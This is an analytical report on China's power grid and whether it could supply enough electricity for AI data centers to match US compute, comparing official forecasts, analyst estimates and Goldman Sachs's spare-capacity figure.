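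The power-system plan doesn't give a total for coal and gas capacity, but its percentages imply an increase of about 400 GW by 2030. Coal and gas plants overall would then run at about 41% of capacity, down from 47% (both measured against year-end capacity), so China would be building many of the new plants mainly as backup.

China may well exceed its 1,500 GW target. The target averages 300 GW a year, a little over half of what China added in 2025, and BloombergNEF expects more than 3,400 GW over five years, according to Bloomberg. But the amount of new electricity wouldn't increase proportionally. If demand grows by 600 TWh a year, plants beyond those needed to meet it will mostly displace coal or stand idle.

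### What the data-center forecasts count

廖 (2026) reports in *去年全国算力中心总用电量1700亿千瓦时* that China's data centers used about 170 TWh in 2025, or 1.6% of national consumption, and that the National Energy Administration expects them to use about 800 TWh in 2030, or 6%. These totals equal average draws of 19 GW and 91 GW. The 630 TWh increase is about a fifth of the growth China expects in total electricity use.

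Other forecasts for 2030 range from about a third of the official figure to nearly all of it. The average draws are this report's calculations, as are the electricity totals for BloombergNEF and Bernstein, which are based on those firms' percentages of national demand.

| Forecast for 2030 | Electricity | Average draw |
|---|---|---|
| BloombergNEF, 2% of demand | about 270 TWh | 31 GW |
| Rystad, announced projects only | 289 TWh | 33 GW |
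| Bernstein, 3% of demand | about 405 TWh | 46 GW |
| Wood Mackenzie, 2025 | 479 TWh | 55 GW |
| Wood Mackenzie, August 2026 | 774 TWh | 88 GW |
| National Energy Administration, May 2026 | about 800 TWh | 91 GW |

The forecasts have risen quickly. In May 2025, 人民日报 (2025), the Communist Party's main newspaper, cited an estimate of just over 400 TWh, half of what officials predicted a year later. Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, raised its forecast from 479 to 774 TWh within about a year, according to TechRadar's *China’s data centres will reportedly use more power than South Korea*. Some comparisons still use 479 TWh, which is more than a third below the consultancy's current forecast.

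Rystad's figure is low mainly because it includes only existing data centers and announced projects. In *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030*, Selvaraju, Deng and colleagues count 32 GW of data centers at the end of 2025 and 28 GW of announced projects due by 2030, and they expect more projects to follow. The 60 GW would use 289 TWh a year, which means drawing 55% of capacity on average. At that rate, China would need about 166 GW of data centers to use 800 TWh a year, nearly three times Rystad's total (own arithmetic).

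Analysts disagree about how much power China's data centers already use. Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* gives a range of 100 to 200 TWh for 2025. Rystad's growth rate implies about 120 TWh. ANI's *Chinas data centre power demand to quadruple to 774 TWh by 2030* reports Wood Mackenzie's forecast that demand will quadruple, which implies about 190 TWh.

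Most of this electricity doesn't go to AI. The official figure covers all computing centers, including those that store files, process payments and host websites. The Swiss bank UBS counts only 5 GW of AI data centers built in China over two years, according to Mint. Running at 60–80% of capacity, they would use 26 to 35 TWh a year, or 15–21% of the 2025 total. Older AI sites would add to that. China will likely have roughly 8 GW of AI chips at the end of 2026, including legally bought Nvidia chips. Even if all of them had run at full power throughout 2025, they would have used about 70 TWh, well under half of the 170 TWh total (own arithmetic).

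UBS expects another 25 GW of AI data centers by 2029. Together with the existing 5 GW, they would use 160 to 210 TWh a year, about a quarter of the official projection for 2030. Either officials expect AI to grow much faster than UBS does, or they expect most of the growth to come from ordinary computing.

The chip supply makes the first explanation hard to accept. If AI accounted for the whole official increase, its average draw would rise by 72 GW, but all the AI chips Chinese companies will make in 2026 draw about 3 GW. Planners may also have chosen a high figure because a power shortage would embarrass them more than a surplus.

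### Setting the estimates beside the plans

The matching estimates are in gigawatts and must first be converted to terawatt-hours. A data center with a PUE of 1.25 that runs at 80% of its capacity uses as much electricity as its IT equipment would use running at full power all year (1.25 × 0.8 = 1), so each gigawatt of IT power corresponds to 8.76 TWh a year. At 60% of capacity, that figure would be a quarter lower.

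On this basis, matching Nvidia's 2026 output at the CloudMatrix's power per chip would take 57 GW and use 499 TWh a year. That is 4.7% of China's 2025 generation and slightly more than that year's growth of 484 TWh. The fuller range of 60 to 71 GW would use 526 to 622 TWh a year, close to the 600 TWh of annual growth that officials expect through 2030.

The table compares each estimate with four additions. The first three percentage columns compare electricity, and the last compares facility power with UBS's 25 GW. All percentages are this report's own calculations.

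| US compute to match | Chinese IT power | Electricity a year | Growth in generation, 2025 (484 TWh) | Expected growth in use, 2026–2030 (3,000 TWh) | Official data-center growth to 2030 (630 TWh) | New AI data centers by 2029, UBS (25 GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, August 2026 | 2.0 to 6.9 GW | 18 to 60 TWh | 4–12% | 1–2% | 3–10% | 10–35% |
| US stock, end of 2025 | 36 to 45 GW | 315 to 394 TWh | 65–81% | 11–13% | 50–63% | 180–225% |
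| Nvidia's 2026 output | 60 to 71 GW | 526 to 622 TWh | 109–129% | 18–21% | 83–99% | 300–355% |
| US stock, end of 2026 | 83 to 103 GW | 727 to 902 TWh | 150–186% | 24–30% | 115–143% | 415–515% |
| US stock, 2030 | 220 to 520 GW | 1,930 to 4,560 TWh | 400–940% | 64–152% | 306–723% | 1,100–2,600% |

A Chinese equivalent of Colossus 2 would be smaller than any of these. Officials expect data centers to use at least 100 TWh more each year, and matching Colossus 2 would take two to seven months of that growth. It could also take up to a third of UBS's forecast.

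China's grid is growing enough to supply the power needed to match one year of Nvidia's chips, but its data-center plans are too small. The match would take nearly all the extra electricity that officials expect data centers to use by 2030, and at least three times the AI capacity that UBS expects by 2029. Nvidia will also ship more chips the next year. Matching its 2028 output would take about 220 GW, or 1,930 TWh a year, which is more than three years of growth in Chinese electricity use.

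To match the US stock of AI compute in 2030, China would need between two thirds and one and a half times all the new electricity it expects to use by then, including the power for electric cars, factories and homes. The top of that range comes from Bernstein's high US forecast and a constant power ratio of 4, so it isn't a central estimate. Even the low end would require China to reorganize much of its power planning around AI.

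China could get part of this from plants it already has. Its thermal plants ran at less than half their capacity in 2025. At 60%, the plants in place at the end of that year would have produced about 1,760 TWh more than they did, which is nearly twice what it would take to match the US stock of AI compute at the end of 2026. The main drawback would be burning more coal. Another 500 TWh of coal power in 2030, about what the 57 GW would use, would cut the non-fossil share of generation from the planned 50% to about 48% (own arithmetic).

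The chips that Chinese companies actually make need very little electricity compared with what the grid could supply. The chips made in 2026 would use about 26 TWh a year, or 5% of the growth in China's electricity generation in 2025.

### Goldman's 400 GW of spare capacity

The most widely repeated figure for China's power surplus comes from Goldman Sachs, which estimates that the country will have about 400 GW of spare capacity by 2030, more than three times what the world's data centers will need. *China could be the 'big winner' in the AI race* (Gordon, 2026) repeats the figure without explaining what it includes. *America Could Lose AI Race Against China Due To Power Crunch* (Cingari, 2025) gives the fullest account, describing the figure as "effective" spare capacity equal to 25% of China's peak summer demand.

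"Effective" almost certainly means that Goldman discounted wind and solar heavily. China's nameplate capacity will exceed its peak demand by more than 3,000 GW in 2030, so the 400 GW must be close to firm power, the output that grid operators can count on when demand is highest. Cingari doesn't give the discounts Goldman used or the number of coal plants it expects.

The estimate of peak demand looks low. If 400 GW is 25% of the peak, the peak is 1,600 GW. That is only about 5% above average demand, which is 1,530 GW if consumption is 13,400 TWh a year, and the peak on a hot summer evening should be much higher than that. The power-system plan suggests a peak of about 2,000 GW, because its goal for the demand that customers can cut at peak times is given both as over 100 GW and as more than 5% of maximum load.

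A rough count from the official targets supports a figure a little below Goldman's, even with the higher peak. It assumes that 90% of fossil and nuclear capacity and 60% of conventional hydropower are available at the peak, and it ignores wind and solar altogether:

- Coal and gas: 1,890 GW × 0.9 = 1,700 GW
- Nuclear: 110 GW × 0.9 = 100 GW
- Conventional hydropower: 410 GW × 0.6 = 245 GW
- Pumped-storage hydropower: 160 GW
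- Batteries and other new storage reserved for peak hours: 140 GW

The total is about 2,350 GW, which leaves 350 GW above a 2,000 GW peak (own arithmetic). Storage provides 300 GW of that. It can cover a few hours of high demand, but other plants then have to recharge it, while a data center keeps drawing power all night.

Grid operators can't allocate the whole margin, because they need a reserve for breakdowns and heat waves. Goldman treats 15% as critically tight for US grids. By its figures for China, peak demand could rise by about 140 GW before the margin fell to that level, but by the rough count above, it could rise by only about 40 GW. Matching Nvidia's 2026 output would take 75 to 89 GW of facility power, which is within the 140 GW but exceeds the 40 GW by 35 to 49 GW. China added 91 GW of thermal capacity in 2025, so it could close that gap in about a year. Matching the US stock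 of AI compute in 2030 would take 275 to 650 GW, well above either figure.

China's power-system plan suggests that the present grid has only a small surplus. It puts the ratio of dependable supply to demand at under 1.1 in 2025 and sets a binding target of more than 1.1 by 2030. The plan doesn't define the ratio, but it presumably refers to the peak, in which case the margin today is less than 10%. The China Electricity Council, the industry association, expected supply to be tight in some regions in the summer of 2026, according to Webull's *Electricity consumption is expected to increase by 5%-6% year-on-year in 2026*. By late May, the load on the southern grid had set 20 records that year and reached 275 GW. Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, links the rising evening load partly to data centers and overnight car charging.

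Many other users will compete for the spare capacity. Bloomberg reports that industry and electric vehicles will each add more demand than data centers through 2030, and Cingari mentions aluminum smelting. China had about 44 million electric and hybrid vehicles at the end of 2025, and the government wants enough chargers for more than 110 million by 2030. Goldman presumably included most of this growth in its forecast of peak demand. If so, the spare capacity is what remains after meeting that growth and the demand from the data centers Goldman expected in late 2025, before the official projection of 800 TWh came out.

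The comparison with the world's data centers is the weakest part of the claim. It assumes they will need about 120 GW in 2030, but Goldman also says the United States has over 50 GW of data centers, or 44% of the world total, which means the world already has about 115 GW. The 120 GW may refer to average draw or to growth. The think tank RAND, which Mint cites, has estimated that AI data centers alone could need 327 GW by 2030. China's 400 GW would be about 1.2 times that estimate, instead of three times world demand.

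### Where the spare electricity is

Much of China's surplus wind and solar power is in the west, far from most users. Grid operators sometimes curtail it, turning plants down because the lines are full or nobody needs the power. In the first half of 2025, they curtailed 6.6% of solar output nationwide and 34% in Tibet, according to The Daily Star. The government now accepts more waste in order to build quickly, and plans to use about 90% of potential wind and solar output in 2030. If the 4,000 TWh target is what remains after a 10% loss, China would curtail about 440 TWh that year, nearly as much as Chinese chips would use to match Nvidia's 2026 output (own arithmetic). But that electricity would come at midday and on windy days, and operators want to run expensive chips around the clock.

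Transmission helps somewhat. Li puts the capacity of the lines between China's regional grids at over 380 GW, and the government plans to raise west-to-east transmission capacity from 340 GW to more than 420 GW by 2030. The other option is to build the data centers beside the power plants, which officials have encouraged since 2021. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough* (2026) reports that some of these western sites stand mostly idle because they lack fast network links, skilled staff and nearby customers. Such sites suit training a model better than answering users, because training doesn't require immediate replies. Huawei's chips also need the most extra power for training.

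New sites can connect to the grid faster in China than in the US. David Fishman, a consultant in Shanghai, told Bloomberg that getting a connection is "a non-issue in China", while some American utilities tell data-center developers to wait for years. For Chinese companies, the extra electricity that domestic chips need has so far been mainly a matter of cost. Since November 2025, local governments have offered data centers that use Chinese chips subsidies of up to half of their electricity bills, according to The Strategist.
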